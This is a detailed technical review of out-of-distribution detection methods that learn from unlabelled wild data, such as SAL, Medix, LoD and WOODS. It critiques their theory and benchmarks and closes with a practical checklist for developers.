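The proof of this part only counts images and doesn't depend on any property of medians. If a log of 10,000 images contains 1,000 deer, the ideal filter keeps 9,000 images and discards 1,000. Even if all the discarded images are familiar, they make up only 1,000 of the 9,000 familiar images, or 11% (0.1/0.9). Any filter that discards 1,000 images satisfies this bound, including one that chooses them at random or one that keeps every deer. The paper calls this term "unavoidable", although a perfect filter would discard no familiar images.

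Theorem 4.4 bounds the share of outliers that the ideal filter keeps. It does use the median, and it assumes that the average outlier gradient is far enough from the ID average. Its main term is (1 − π)/(2π), and it applies for π up to 0.5. The next table compares both terms with the average result of keeping a random subset of the right size:

| π | Familiar images discarded, bound | Familiar images discarded, random subset | Outliers kept, bound | Outliers kept, random subset |
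|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 10% | 450% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 43% | 30% | 117% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 40% | 75% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Neither bound is ever lower than the random result, so the theorems don't show that Medix filters better than chance. The first bound is also useless at π = 0.5, the share in the paper's main experiments.

Theorem 4.2 also limits how far the median of the kept images can be from the ID average. The filter could choose exactly the familiar images, so the best subset must match the average at least as well as they do. The limit is loose: with 2,048 coordinates, 10,000 wild images and 95% confidence, it is about 6.5 times the assumed spread of familiar gradients in each coordinate, and it grows slowly as more wild images are logged.

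Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only the ideal filter and that the evidence for the practical procedure is experimental. The ideal filter also needs the exact number of familiar images, so a developer couldn't use it even with unlimited computing power.

### How well Medix works

The experiments use the CIFAR set-up of Katz-Samuels and colleagues, but with π = 0.5 instead of 0.1. On CIFAR-10, Medix has an average FPR95 of 0.80%, compared with 3.40% for WOODS. On CIFAR-100, the paper reports 5.42% for Medix and 6.74% for WOODS. However, the five CIFAR-100 results for Medix average 5.03%, which would make the gain over WOODS 1.71 points rather than 1.32. The paper also misreports the average AUROC as 98.96%, when the individual results average 98.56%.

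Abbas and colleagues mix familiar images and outliers across the whole dataset. They point out that the earlier methods WOODS and SAL assume a fixed share of outliers in each training batch. Mixing across the whole dataset is more realistic, because a real log doesn't come in batches with known proportions.

Medix does not always beat WOODS, despite the paper's claim that it "outperforms existing methods across the board". With ImageNet-1K as the known classes and textures as outliers, WOODS has a lower FPR95 than Medix (5.43% versus 7.53%). With house numbers as outliers, both methods are almost perfect.

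Medix's results on new kinds of outlier are also weaker than those of two methods that need no wild data. Abbas and colleagues trained a CIFAR-100 model with 300K Random Images as the wild outliers and tested it on house numbers. Medix reached 41.29%, far better than WOODS at 69.41% and Outlier Exposure at 68.80%. But in the paper's main table, the two methods without wild data did better on the same test. KNN+ reached 32.21%, and ASH, which trims the network's internal signals, reached 21.36%.

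To test whether the median matters, Abbas and colleagues replaced it with a simpler filter that selects images with low softmax confidence. They kept the same second stage. The figures are FPR95 in per cent:

| Known classes and outliers | Low-confidence filter | Outlier Exposure, no filter | Medix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 24.18 | 1.13 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10, textures | 52.62 | 7.75 | 0.96 |
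| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 35.43 | 2.86 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100, textures | 55.54 | 22.86 | 8.02 |

As with SAL and GradNorm, a poor filter is much worse than none, which is good evidence that the median filter selects useful candidates. Abbas and colleagues also filtered a mix of CIFAR-10 images and house numbers. Their coordinate-by-coordinate median caught a significantly larger share of the outliers than the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. Abbas and colleagues cite an error rate of 12.5% to explain the results in the table, but that rate comes from a simulation with points on a plane.

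That simulation is not very reassuring, because the outliers form a single cluster whose centre is about 37 standard deviations from the nearest familiar one. Almost any distance threshold would separate them perfectly. The paper also describes the 12.5% both as the share of outliers missed and as an error from familiar points among the candidates. SAL's reported error from familiar points was 6.4% in a similar simulation.

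Two other checks use easy outliers. Discarding images with uncertain predicted labels before filtering left FPR95 at 0.01%, where there was hardly any room for improvement. Halving k raised FPR95 on house numbers from 0.16% to 0.68%, which is still low. Neither check measures how sensitive Medix is to these changes on harder outliers such as Places365.

### Labelling the whole log as one extra class

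Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LoD*, use a different signal: how easily a network learns a deliberately wrong label. For the driving model, with its classes car, lorry and bicycle, the method works like this:

1. Add a fourth class, "logged", and give that label to every wild image.
2. Train a network on the labelled images and the log together.
3. Record the loss on each wild image during training, and average it over the epochs.
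4. Use K-means, a standard clustering method, to split these averages into two groups.
5. Treat the group with the lower losses as candidate outliers, and train a detector on them as SAL does.

The label "logged" contradicts what the network learns about sunny cars from the labelled set, so the loss on logged sunny cars stays high. The loss on logged deer falls quickly because nothing in the labelled set contradicts their label. ERD, by Țifrea and colleagues, uses the same conflict, but it labels the logged data with a known class and trains several networks, whereas LoD's filter needs only one.

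We can calculate both losses in an ideal case, where the labelled and wild images have equal total weight in the loss and the network learns the correct probabilities. At π = 0.1, for every unit of weight on labelled familiar images, there are 0.9 units on familiar images labelled "logged". The network can't tell the two kinds apart, so it gives a familiar image the label "logged" with probability 0.9/1.9, or 47%. The loss for that label is −log 0.47, or about 0.75. A clearly separate outlier appears only in the log, so the network gives it the label "logged" with probability close to 1, and its loss is close to 0.

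| Outlier share π | Probability of "logged" for a familiar image | Loss, familiar image | Loss, separate outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49.7% | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 47.4% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 1.10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 2.40 | 0 |

The gap between the losses hardly shrinks when outliers become rare, which is an advantage over a median that moves less and less.

For outliers that overlap with familiar images, the ideal loss is log(1 + h_in/h_wild), where h_in and h_wild are the densities from the theory of novelty detection. Ranking images from lowest to highest loss is therefore the same as ranking them from highest to lowest h_wild/h_in, which Blanchard and colleagues showed to be the best order. In that sense, LoD is a new way to estimate this ratio.

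It also means that LoD selects anything more common in the log than in the training set. A car in heavy snow appears only in the log, so its loss approaches 0 and LoD treats it as an outlier. If lorries are twice as common on the road as in the training set, the probability of "logged" for a lorry rises to 1.8/2.8, or 64%, and its loss drops to 0.44, which is between the two groups. LoD assumes that the log follows the two-part mixture, and a change in conditions or class proportions violates that assumption.

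### Whether the batch ratio controls the label noise

Geng and colleagues fill three quarters of each batch with labelled images (96 of 128) and the rest with wild images. They argue that this ratio controls the label noise, because correctly labelled familiar images outnumber familiar images labelled "logged". This doesn't follow from the loss they give, which averages over the labelled and wild images separately and adds the two averages. Each wild image then has three times the weight of a labelled one. The two groups have equal total weight whatever the ratio, so the ideal probability stays at 47%.

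The argument would work if the loss were a single average over the whole batch. The labelled side would then have three times the weight, the probability would be 0.9/3.9, or 23%, and the loss on a familiar image would rise to 1.47.

Even so, the ratio matters in practice. These results are FPR95 in per cent at π = 0.1. The first two columns use CIFAR-100 as the known classes. In the third, the known classes are six from CIFAR-10, and the network has to reject the other four. In the last, the known classes are four from CIFAR-10, and the network has to reject ten from CIFAR-100.

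| Labelled to wild images per batch | Places365 | Textures | CIFAR-10, six known classes | CIFAR-10, four known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:6 | 10.50 | 8.88 | 3.07 | 8.30 |
| 1:1 | 4.08 | 6.17 | 2.57 | 2.52 |
| 3:1 | 3.34 | 4.79 | 2.56 | 1.50 |
| 6:1 | 3.91 | 3.63 | 2.33 | 1.13 |

More labelled images usually help, although Places365 gets slightly worse at 6:1. They may help because the network sees the wild images less often and has fewer chances to memorise them. If an epoch is one pass through the labelled images, the network sees 18 times as many wild images per epoch at 1:6 as at 3:1. The released program may also average the loss differently from the paper. A developer should check this, because the loss on familiar images depends on the averaging.

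### When the split goes wrong

A network that trains for long enough can memorise which images carry the label "logged". The loss on a logged sunny car then falls towards zero, just like the loss on a deer. Averaging the loss over all epochs helps somewhat, but not much if the network memorises the labels early. If a familiar image has a loss of 0.75 for 20 epochs and 0 for the next 80, its average loss is only 0.15.

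Memorisation doesn't seem to have been a problem in the published experiments. Extending training from 100 to 500 epochs reduced FPR95 from 4.79% to 3.60% on textures, and from 2.56% to 2.31% on the CIFAR-10 split with six known classes. Larger networks, which can memorise more, also did slightly better than the standard one. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the correctly labelled images. However, the experiments used only small photographs and networks with at most 21 million weights.

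Very rare outliers are a more serious concern, because K-means always produces two groups. It chooses them to keep images close to the centre of their group, and isolating a few outliers may improve this less than cutting the large familiar group in half. Suppose the outliers all have a loss of 0, and the familiar losses vary around their ideal value with a standard deviation of 0.2. In a log of 10,000 images:

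- With 1,000 outliers, K-means selects all of them and about 750 familiar images.
- With 100 outliers, it selects all of them and about 4,650 familiar images.

In the second case, about 98% of the candidates are wrong. With no outliers, K-means would still select about half the log. Geng and colleagues tested shares of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so their results don't cover this problem. When each image has a single number, K-means sets a threshold halfway between the two group averages, although Geng and colleagues present the lack of a threshold as an advantage. A developer should plot the losses before trusting the split. Two separate peaks are a good sign, but one broad peak suggests the split is arbitrary.

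Their theory doesn't rule it out either. Proposition 1 considers two classes in neat clusters and gives a lower bound on the gap between the average losses:

gap ≥ 1 − 2 exp(−θ·v + ‖θ‖²σ²/2) − sampling error

Here θ holds the classifier's weights, v is the direction that separates the clusters, and σ measures how spread out the clusters are. For the bound to be positive, θ·v must exceed 0.69. The proof relies on a result about early training, which ensures only that each step has a cosine of at least 1/6 with v. If the weights start at zero and move a distance of 1 in a straight line whose cosine with v is exactly 1/6, θ·v is about 0.17 and the lower bound is −0.69 or lower, so it doesn't guarantee any gap. The proposition also concerns averages, and two groups with different averages can still overlap a lot.

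### Outliers from similar classes

On the standard CIFAR-100 tests, LoD's average FPR95 is 1.63% at π = 0.1, compared with 1.88% for SAL. The difference is small, and Geng and colleagues do not report how much these results vary between runs. The gap is wider at π = 0.9, with 0.65% for LoD and 1.75% for SAL.

Geng and colleagues point out that these tests are fairly easy because the outliers come from different image collections. They therefore built four harder ones. Two divide the classes of a single dataset into known and unknown, and the other two take the known classes from CIFAR-10 and the unknown ones from CIFAR-100. They repeated each test with five random choices of known classes and ran the earlier methods themselves. FPR95 is in per cent:

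| Known classes | Unknown classes | Outlier Exposure, π = 0.1 | SAL, π = 0.1 | LoD, π = 0.1 | Outlier Exposure, π = 0.9 | SAL, π = 0.9 | LoD, π = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 from CIFAR-10 | Other 4 from CIFAR-10 | 30.83 | 12.95 | 2.56 | 6.40 | 12.95 | 2.19 |
| 4 from CIFAR-10 | 10 from CIFAR-100 | 11.40 | 4.76 | 1.50 | 1.56 | 4.30 | 1.04 |
| 4 from CIFAR-10 | 50 from CIFAR-100 | 22.21 | 10.66 | 1.96 | 4.94 | 11.11 | 1.90 |
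| 20 from Tiny ImageNet | Other 180 | 82.30 | 48.35 | 47.61 | 67.45 | 49.19 | 45.24 |

These are the strongest results for LoD. On the CIFAR-10 split at π = 0.1, LoD accepts about one outlier in 40, whereas SAL accepts one in eight. On Tiny ImageNet, which has more unknown classes and fewer images of each, LoD accepts almost half the outliers and hardly improves on SAL.

SAL's results barely change with the outlier share. At an outlier share of π = 0.9, Outlier Exposure without a filter beats SAL on the first three tests. SAL may be missing the same kinds of outlier at every share, so its detector never learns from them. When most of the log is outliers, discarding some of them can do more harm than keeping a few familiar images.

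LoD also detects new outliers better than SAL. On CIFAR-100, with cropped Tiny ImageNet images in the log and resized ones in the test, LoD's FPR95 is 23.54% and SAL's is 43.11%. With the two versions swapped, the figures are 9.67% and 19.30%.

### Clusters and weights

Medix and LoD assess each image by its gradient or its loss. Another option is to group similar images first. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) proposed UDG, which does this during training. UDG combines the classifier with unsupervised clustering and uses the resulting groups to separate familiar images from outliers in the unlabelled set. The familiar images join the labelled ones for classifier training, and the rest serve as the outlier set for Outlier Exposure.

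This uses the familiar part of the log, which SAL, Medix and LoD discard. It could also help with covariate shift, because an image of a snowy car that is grouped with other cars could become a training example. But if the network groups images by weather, the snowy cars may end up with the snowy deer. Similarity in weather and similarity in object compete in the same way in Wang and Li's graph.

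*C-WOE* (Lan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also uses clustering, but it weights the wild images instead of discarding any. It gives probable outliers high weights and probable ID images low ones, and updates the weights during training. Suppose a log contains 1,000 deer images with an average weight of 0.9 and 9,000 familiar images with an average weight of 0.05. The deer then account for 900 units of weight and the familiar images for 450, so two thirds of the training signal comes from real outliers, compared with a tenth without weights.

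A single mistake does less harm with weights than with a filter, because a deer image given a low weight can regain influence later, whereas a discarded one is lost for good. Early mistakes can still reinforce themselves, as with pseudo-labels, if the network that learns from the weights also affects the next set of weights. Lan and colleagues report theoretical guarantees and better results than earlier methods on real benchmarks and simulated data. Hu, Wang and Liu (2026), two of whom also worked on C-WOE, report improvements over other methods in a range of wild-data settings.

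An estimate of the number of outliers would help a developer choose k for Medix or check a K-means split. Liu (2025), in *FlexUOD*, argues that unsupervised outlier detectors are unreliable because they can't estimate this number, and proposes an estimate that existing detectors can use. Any such estimate has to make assumptions about the data, because Blanchard and colleagues proved that wild data gives no general upper bound on π.

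### Comparing the filters

The papers on SAL, Medix and LoD all include CIFAR-100 results at π = 0.5. The figures are FPR95 in per cent:

| Test outliers | Outlier Exposure | WOODS | Medix | SAL | LoD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 2.86 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Scenes, resized (LSUN-R) | 1.25 | 1.24 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Scenes, cropped (LSUN-C) | 4.13 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
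| Textures | 22.86 | 9.95 | 8.02 | 5.64 | 3.72 |
| Places (Places365) | 40.21 | 21.87 | 15.99 | 1.27 | 1.53 |
| Average | 14.26 | 6.74 | 5.03 | 1.40 | 1.05 |

The Medix average here is the mean of its five results, not the 5.42% in the paper.

Abbas and colleagues claim that Medix beats every baseline, but on CIFAR this holds only because SAL isn't one of them. None of their tables includes SAL, although they cite it and copy its second stage. They also cite LoD without testing it. By the published figures, Medix accepts more than three times as many outliers as SAL, and most of the gap comes from Places365. The two methods train their detectors in much the same way, which suggests that SAL's filter is better than the median one, but the way Medix mixes its data might also explain some of the gap. Only a direct comparison on the same log could separate the two explanations.

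The papers agree on SAL's score, but it has not been independently confirmed. *LoD* gives exactly the SAL averages that Du and colleagues published at π = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The results for the individual outlier sets at π = 0.1 also match, so Geng and colleagues almost certainly copied the numbers.

The closest thing to a replication is a test with new outliers, using CIFAR-10 as the known classes. Du and colleagues took the wild outliers from all 300K Random Images, and Geng and colleagues from a sample of 25,000. SAL's average FPR95 was similar in the two studies, at 7.50% and 8.08%. Outlier Exposure's was 17.92% in the first and 56.53% in the second, so the smaller sample, or some other difference between the studies, affected it far more than SAL. LoD averaged 5.67%, compared with 10.30% for KNN+, which uses no wild data.

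The next table compares how the filters work. The last column repeats the CIFAR-100 averages at π = 0.5 where they exist.

| Method | What the filter needs | How it sets the cut-off | Cost of filtering | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAL | A trained classifier and gradients for labelled and wild images | Accepts about 95% of labelled ID images | One gradient per image and one singular vector | 1.40% |
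| Medix | The same gradients, plus values for k and ε | Removes k images per round until the reductions fall below ε | 75 to 91 minutes for about 15,000 images | 5.03% |
| LoD | Labelled images to train alongside the log | K-means splits the average losses in two | One extra training run of 100 epochs | 1.05% |
| UDG | Labelled images and a clustering task | Uses the groups that form during training | Clustering throughout training | Not tested in these comparisons |
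| C-WOE | Wild images and clustering | Assigns weights instead of a cut-off | Weight updates throughout training | Better than earlier methods, according to Lan and colleagues |

SAL's cut-off is the easiest to interpret because it fixes the share of familiar images that the filter wrongly selects. At π = 0.01, a 5% error among 9,900 familiar images produces 495 wrong candidates and at most 100 right ones. LoD can do worse if K-means splits the familiar group in half, but its losses should still rank the outliers first. A developer could combine the two methods by keeping LoD's losses and selecting only the lowest few per cent. Labelling a hundred of the selected images would then show whether most are outliers.

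## Choosing settings and judging the detector

Medix needs a value for k, SCONE needs a margin and WOODS needs a step size for enforcing its caps. Researchers could check these settings against known outliers when they designed the methods, but a developer has to choose them without knowing which images in the log show deer.

### Where clean outliers enter the experiments

In the stationary setting, Katz-Samuels and colleagues used 70% of each outlier collection for training and validation, and kept the rest for the test. Within that 70%, they used 30% of the images for validation. Out of 10,000 images of house numbers, for example, 4,900 would go into the mixture, 2,100 would help to choose the settings and 3,000 would form the test set. The 2,100 validation images are all confirmed outliers from the same source as the test outliers.

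This help probably made little difference, because there were few settings to choose from. WOODS had six combinations of γ and μ, while Outlier Exposure and energy fine-tuning each had three values of λ. But a developer with 2,100 confirmed photographs of deer could simply train on them. In Shah's test on leaf photographs, energy fine-tuning with clean outliers did much better than WOODS with a mixture.

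The non-stationary results are more realistic in this respect, because the researchers chose the settings using validation outliers from 300K Random Images rather than the kinds of outlier in the test.

### Choosing settings from unlabelled data

A developer should set the detector's threshold on labelled ID images held out from training. Training images tend to have lower energies than new ones, so a threshold set on them would reject too many ID inputs in deployment. Using more held-out images gives a more precise estimate of the acceptance rate. If a threshold accepts 950 of 1,000 held-out images, the true rate could be from about 93.6% to 96.4%. With 10,000 images, the range narrows to about 94.6% to 95.4%.

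For the other settings, Katz-Samuels and colleagues describe in an appendix how to use a held-out part of the log:

1. Train one detector for each combination of settings.
2. Give each detector a threshold that accepts 95% of held-out ID images.
3. Count how many held-out wild images each one accepts.
4. Keep the detector that accepts the fewest.

This works for the same reason as WOODS: at a fixed TPR, accepting fewer wild images means accepting fewer outliers.

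Suppose two detectors have FPRs of 20% and 10%. In a log of 10,000 images with π = 0.1, they accept 8,750 and 8,650 images, a difference of 100. With only 1,000 held-out ID images, the error in each threshold typically changes the accepted count by about 62, so the worse detector could easily accept fewer images than the better one. With 10,000 held-out images, the typical error falls to about 20. At π = 0.01, the accepted counts differ by only ten images, and even 10,000 held-out images aren't enough to tell reliably which detector is better.

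Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove that, as the data grows, the detector chosen this way performs close to the best one available. This proof is more useful than the one for training WOODS because its complexity term depends on a handful of finished detectors rather than on everything a neural network could learn. They don't test the procedure experimentally.

Like WOODS, this procedure favours detectors that reject snowy cars along with the deer.

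Bai and colleagues therefore interpret the same kind of count differently when they choose SCONE's margin η. They train a detector with each of eight margins from 0 to −50 and measure the share of a held-out mixture that each detector rejects at an energy of zero. They look for a sudden drop in this share, which suggests that the detector has stopped rejecting most of the noisy images. In their main example, the drop comes between −2 and −10, so they choose −10.

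This needs no clean outliers, and in the example it finds a good margin. But the size of the drop depends on how much of the log is known classes in new conditions. If they make up a tenth of the log, the drop can't be much larger than ten points, and a developer could mistake it for noise.

The chosen margin may also be a poor trade-off for such a log. When a tenth of the mixture was noisy, SCONE raised accuracy on noisy images from 73.65% to 78.27% compared with WOODS, but FPR95 rose from 1.47% to 10.61%. At these rates, in a log of 10,000 images with 1,000 noisy ones and 1,000 outliers, SCONE would label 46 more noisy images correctly but accept 91 more outliers. It is the better choice only if accepting an outlier is less than about half as harmful as mislabelling an image from a known class.

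The rejected share can also miss large changes in the detector's performance. It hardly changes between η = −10 and η = −20, although FPR95 almost doubles. A developer who knew that outliers made up about 10% of the log would at least know roughly what share the detector should reject.

### Estimating the outlier share

The log alone can't fix the outlier share π. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) gives the reason in one line of algebra. Let κ be the largest ID share that is consistent with the log, and let M be the distribution of everything else. For any δ between 0 and κ,

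P_wild = κ P_in + (1 − κ) M = (κ − δ) P_in + (1 − κ + δ) K

Here K is a mixture of M and familiar-looking inputs. Both versions describe exactly the same images.

With κ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, a log of 10,000 images could contain 9,000 familiar images and 1,000 deer. It could equally contain 8,000 familiar images, 1,000 deer and 1,000 posters that look just like real cars, lorries and bicycles. The model should reject the posters, so π is 10% in the first case and 20% in the second. More images wouldn't help tell the two cases apart, because their distributions are identical.

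The usual solution is to assume irreducibility, meaning that the outlier distribution doesn't contain the ID distribution as one of its parts. The posters violate this assumption. When it holds, the true ID share is κ, the largest ID share consistent with the wild distribution. κ is the smallest value of h_wild/h_in, which occurs where familiar images are common and outliers are practically absent. If outliers are everywhere at least a quarter as dense as familiar images, a true π of 10% is estimated as 7.5% at most.

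Even a correct assumption doesn't guarantee a good estimate. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021) notes that, in the worst case, any estimator can converge arbitrarily slowly. *DEDPUL* (2019) avoids the assumption by estimating only the upper limit on the ID share, which gives the smallest plausible π.

*A Flexible Procedure for Mixture Proportion Estimation in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Lin, 2018) presents a practical estimator. It trains a classifier to separate labelled ID inputs from unlabelled ones, which reduces each input to a single number. It then applies a method from multiple testing, the branch of statistics that deals with many hypothesis tests at once.

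A simple method of this kind computes, for each new wild image, the share of held-out ID images that look at least as unfamiliar to the classifier. This share is a p-value for the hypothesis that the image is familiar. The p-values of familiar images are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so half are above 0.5, while nearly all those of deer should be close to 0. If 4,520 of 10,000 wild images have p-values above 0.5, the log contains about 9,040 familiar images, and π is about 9.6%.

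That would be a good estimate for a log with 1,000 deer, 20 of which have p-values above 0.5. Its standard error is about one percentage point even with a very large held-out set, which is as large as the share itself when π = 0.01. Lin proves that two estimators of this general type converge to the right answer and reports competitive results on simulated waveforms and protein data, which are very different from photographs of roads. Snowy cars would also get low p-values, so on a road the method would estimate the combined share of deer and snowy cars.

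A person can separate the two. At ten seconds per image, labelling 300 random images takes 50 minutes. If π is 0.1, the sample will contain about 30 outliers, and the estimate will have a standard error of 1.7 points. If the sample contains only three outliers, the true share is probably between 0.2% and 2.9%. The same labels can also be used to estimate π_c. If the share of outliers found by hand is clearly higher than the estimate from unlabelled data, the log probably contains outliers that are hard to tell from familiar images using the classifier, which are the ones a filter is most likely to miss.

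### Checking the candidate outliers

The outlier share largely determines how many of a filter's candidates are real outliers. The next table takes the filtering errors that Du and colleagues reported for SAL on CIFAR-100, with textures as outliers, and applies them to 10,000 wild images. They didn't test shares below 0.05, so the last row assumes that the rates for π = 0.1 still hold.

| Outlier share π | Outliers selected | Familiar images selected | Candidates that are real outliers |
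|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 700 | 333 | 68% |
| 0.05 | 315 | 295 | 52% |
| 0.01 | 70 | 366 | 16% |

At π = 0.01, five in six candidates are familiar images, which the detector would learn to reject. The actual result could be worse, because rare outliers may no longer determine the direction SAL uses for its scores. If the filter missed 90% of the outliers, only about 3% of the candidates would be outliers.

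A few labels are enough to tell a purity of 68% from one of 16%. If at least five of eleven randomly chosen candidates are real outliers, 68% is the better guess. This rule is wrong about 3% of the time in the worse of the two cases. With 20 labels and a cut-off of eight, it is wrong less than 1% of the time. Measuring the purity takes more labels, and 100 give an estimate to within about nine percentage points.

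Finding out what the filter missed is much harder. At π = 0.1, the 8,967 images it left behind include 300 outliers, so labelling 300 of those images at random would uncover about ten. At π = 0.01, finding ten would require around 3,200 labels.

### How many alarms are real

The same arithmetic applies to the finished detector. SAL's average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 is 1.88%, at a threshold that rejects 5% of ID inputs. For 10,000 inputs, this gives the following results:

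| Outlier share in use | Outliers rejected | Familiar inputs rejected | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 981 | 450 | 69% |
| 0.01 | 98 | 495 | 17% |
| 0.001 | 10 | 500 | 2% |

At π = 0.01, a detector with a nearly perfect FPR95 still raises five false alarms for every real one. A camera that takes ten pictures a second records 10,000 in under 17 minutes, so 495 false alarms among them would average one every two seconds. The alarms would probably come in bursts because neighbouring frames look alike, but there would still be too many for a driver to tolerate.

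A lower FPR95 hardly changes the share of alarms that are real. The best WOODS variant has an FPR95 of 7.80% on the same benchmark, so it rejects 92 of the 100 outliers where SAL rejects 98. Both reject 495 familiar inputs. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to reject less than 1% of familiar inputs while catching nearly all the deer. FPR95 doesn't show whether it can. A developer should measure the share of outliers accepted at the threshold the system will use, and calculate the number of alarms per day from that.

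These counts also leave out the snowy cars. If a tenth of the inputs show known classes in snow and the detector rejects 30% of them, that adds another 300 false alarms.

### What the standard benchmark rewards

Most of the results for WOODS and SAL come from mixtures of small image collections. Researchers cropped, resized and compressed these collections in different ways, and a detector could learn to recognise those differences instead of unknown classes.

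Results on two sets of LSUN scenes, one cropped and one resized, suggest that image preparation can greatly affect how well a detector does. For a CIFAR-100 classifier without wild data, the energy score has an FPR95 of 35.32% on the cropped scenes and 79.47% on the resized ones. The Mahalanobis score does better on the resized scenes, with 21.23% compared with 91.18% on the cropped ones. Both sets show scenes, so the type of content can't easily explain such large differences.

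300K Random Images provides another clue. It is a subset of 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 also come. Known classes and outliers therefore have a similar origin, which gives a detector fewer differences in preparation to exploit. The figures below are FPR95 in per cent at π = 0.1, with wild and test outliers from the same collection:

| Method and known classes | Average over the five usual outlier sets | 300K Random Images |
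|---|---|---|
| WOODS, CIFAR-100 | 11.53 | 55.51 |
| WOODS, CIFAR-10 | 3.77 | 19.82 |
| SAL, CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 10.20 |

Error rates are about five times as high for WOODS and 14 times as high for SAL. The random images are also more varied and the models were trained for half as long, so a similar origin may explain only part of the increase. But images from one car's camera also share an origin, so the right-hand column is the better guide to a real log.

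The standard design also favours methods that use wild data, because the wild and test outliers come from the same source, which the other methods never see. Du and colleagues report that SAL's FPR95 is 44.52 points lower than that of KNN+ and 40.93 points lower than that of ASH, the best method without wild data in the same table. Both gaps reflect SAL's exposure to outliers from the test source as well as its design. Each wild-data model is also trained and tested on only one kind of outlier, whereas a car might meet deer, delivery robots and fallen trees in the same week.

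There are good reasons for this design. The methods are meant for a stationary setting, and it is reasonable to assume one for deer on the same road. Comparisons among WOODS, SAL and Outlier Exposure are also fair in this respect, because all three trained on the same kind of mixture.

Differences in the number of labels also complicate the comparison. SAL had half as many labelled images as the methods without wild data, which favours those methods. But some wild-data methods may also have benefited from the full labelled set. Bai and colleagues started SCONE from an existing CIFAR-10 classifier, and the classifier behind their baselines had been trained on the complete dataset. If these were the same classifier, it had already been trained on the labels of the 25,000 familiar images that later served as unlabelled wild data.

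WOODS may have had the same head start. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 94.84%, the same as the classifier trained on all the labels, while SAL reaches 93.65%. The head start might explain why SAL is less accurate than WOODS. It would also make the familiar part of the mixture easier to recognise than it would be in a real log.

Three changes would make the comparisons fairer:

- **Order the data by time.** Train on the log up to a certain date and test on what came later. A random split of a road log would put neighbouring frames of the same deer in both halves.
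- **Keep some kinds of outlier out of the log.** Report results separately for kinds that the log contained and kinds that it didn't.
- **Give every method the same labels.** This includes any confirmed outliers used for validation, since a competing method could train on them.

### Comparing with detectors that need no log

Some existing results come close to a test with unfamiliar outliers. The next table gives average FPR95 over the five usual test sets, in per cent, with π = 0.1 for the methods that use wild data:

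| Method | Outliers in the wild data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | No wild data | 32.87 | 72.12 |
| ASH | No wild data | 17.03 | 42.81 |
| KNN+ | No wild data | 10.30 | 46.40 |
| WOODS | 300K Random Images | 9.64 | 54.31 |
| SAL | 300K Random Images | 7.50 | – |
| WOODS | Same as in the test | 3.77 | 11.53 |
| SAL | Same as in the test | 0.71 | 1.88 |

When the log contains the outliers to be detected, WOODS does much better than any method without wild data. When it doesn't, the advantage is small on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 WOODS does worse than both ASH and KNN+. Most of its deficit against ASH comes from house numbers and textures, and it still does better on the resized scenes and Places365.

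The main experiments on WOODS, SCONE and SAL don't show whether collecting a log is better than using the strongest detectors of 2025 and 2026, because they don't follow the OpenOOD benchmark or include detectors built on large vision-language models. The newest method without wild data in Du and colleagues' comparison is ASH, from 2023. In Zhang and colleagues' OpenOOD results, even clean auxiliary outliers barely helped on the 200-class subset of ImageNet, which is a reason for caution.

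Vision-language models are an important omission because they offer another source of information about outliers. They learn from captioned images and can rate how well a picture matches a phrase. A developer could give such a model the names of the three known classes and a list of other things that appear on roads. The detector would then reject a picture that matches "deer" better than "car". This method needs no log or further training.

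The model has probably seen many captioned photographs of deer, so unlike the energy score, it can't be said to work without outlier data. It should do well on things with common names. A log could be more useful for detecting a new delivery robot or a fault in the car's own camera, if it already contains examples of them. Only a test on later images from the same road would show which advantage matters more.

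A developer can run that test on two detectors without knowing every outlier. Each detector flags the 500 images it scores as most suspicious from the same 10,000 later images. The developer then labels all the flagged images and counts the real outliers each detector found. Both detectors raise the same number of alarms, so the one that finds more real outliers is better at that workload. This takes at most 1,000 labels, or less than three hours.

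### A checklist

1. Draw a random sample from the log and keep the most recent period for testing. Run a drift test between earlier periods to see how quickly conditions change.
2. Label 300 random images as a known class or an outlier, and mark those that show known classes in new conditions. Use the counts to estimate π_s and π_c.
3. Reserve several thousand labelled ID images that no training step uses, and set the threshold on them. Check it on the known-class images from step 2, including the snowy cars.
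4. Test a few detectors that need no log, including one built on a vision-language model. If the best of them is good enough, stop here.
5. If outliers make up 1% of the log or less, find and label more of them before relying on an automatic filter.
6. If π_c is close to zero, choose settings by the number of held-out wild images that each detector accepts. Otherwise, compare the settings on hand-labelled images, because that number rewards the rejection of snowy cars.
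7. Before training on a filter's candidates, label 20 at random. If fewer than eight are outliers, change the filter or label the candidates by hand.
8. Work out the number of true and false alarms per day at the estimated outlier share. Adjust the threshold until people can handle the workload, then measure again how many outliers get through.
9. Compare the new detector with the best one from step 4 on the most recent period, at equal numbers of alarms. Add a kind of outlier that the log didn't contain and report it separately.
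10. Deploy the new detector only if it wins that comparison by enough to justify the cost of the log. Keep the old one available, and repeat the comparison when conditions change.
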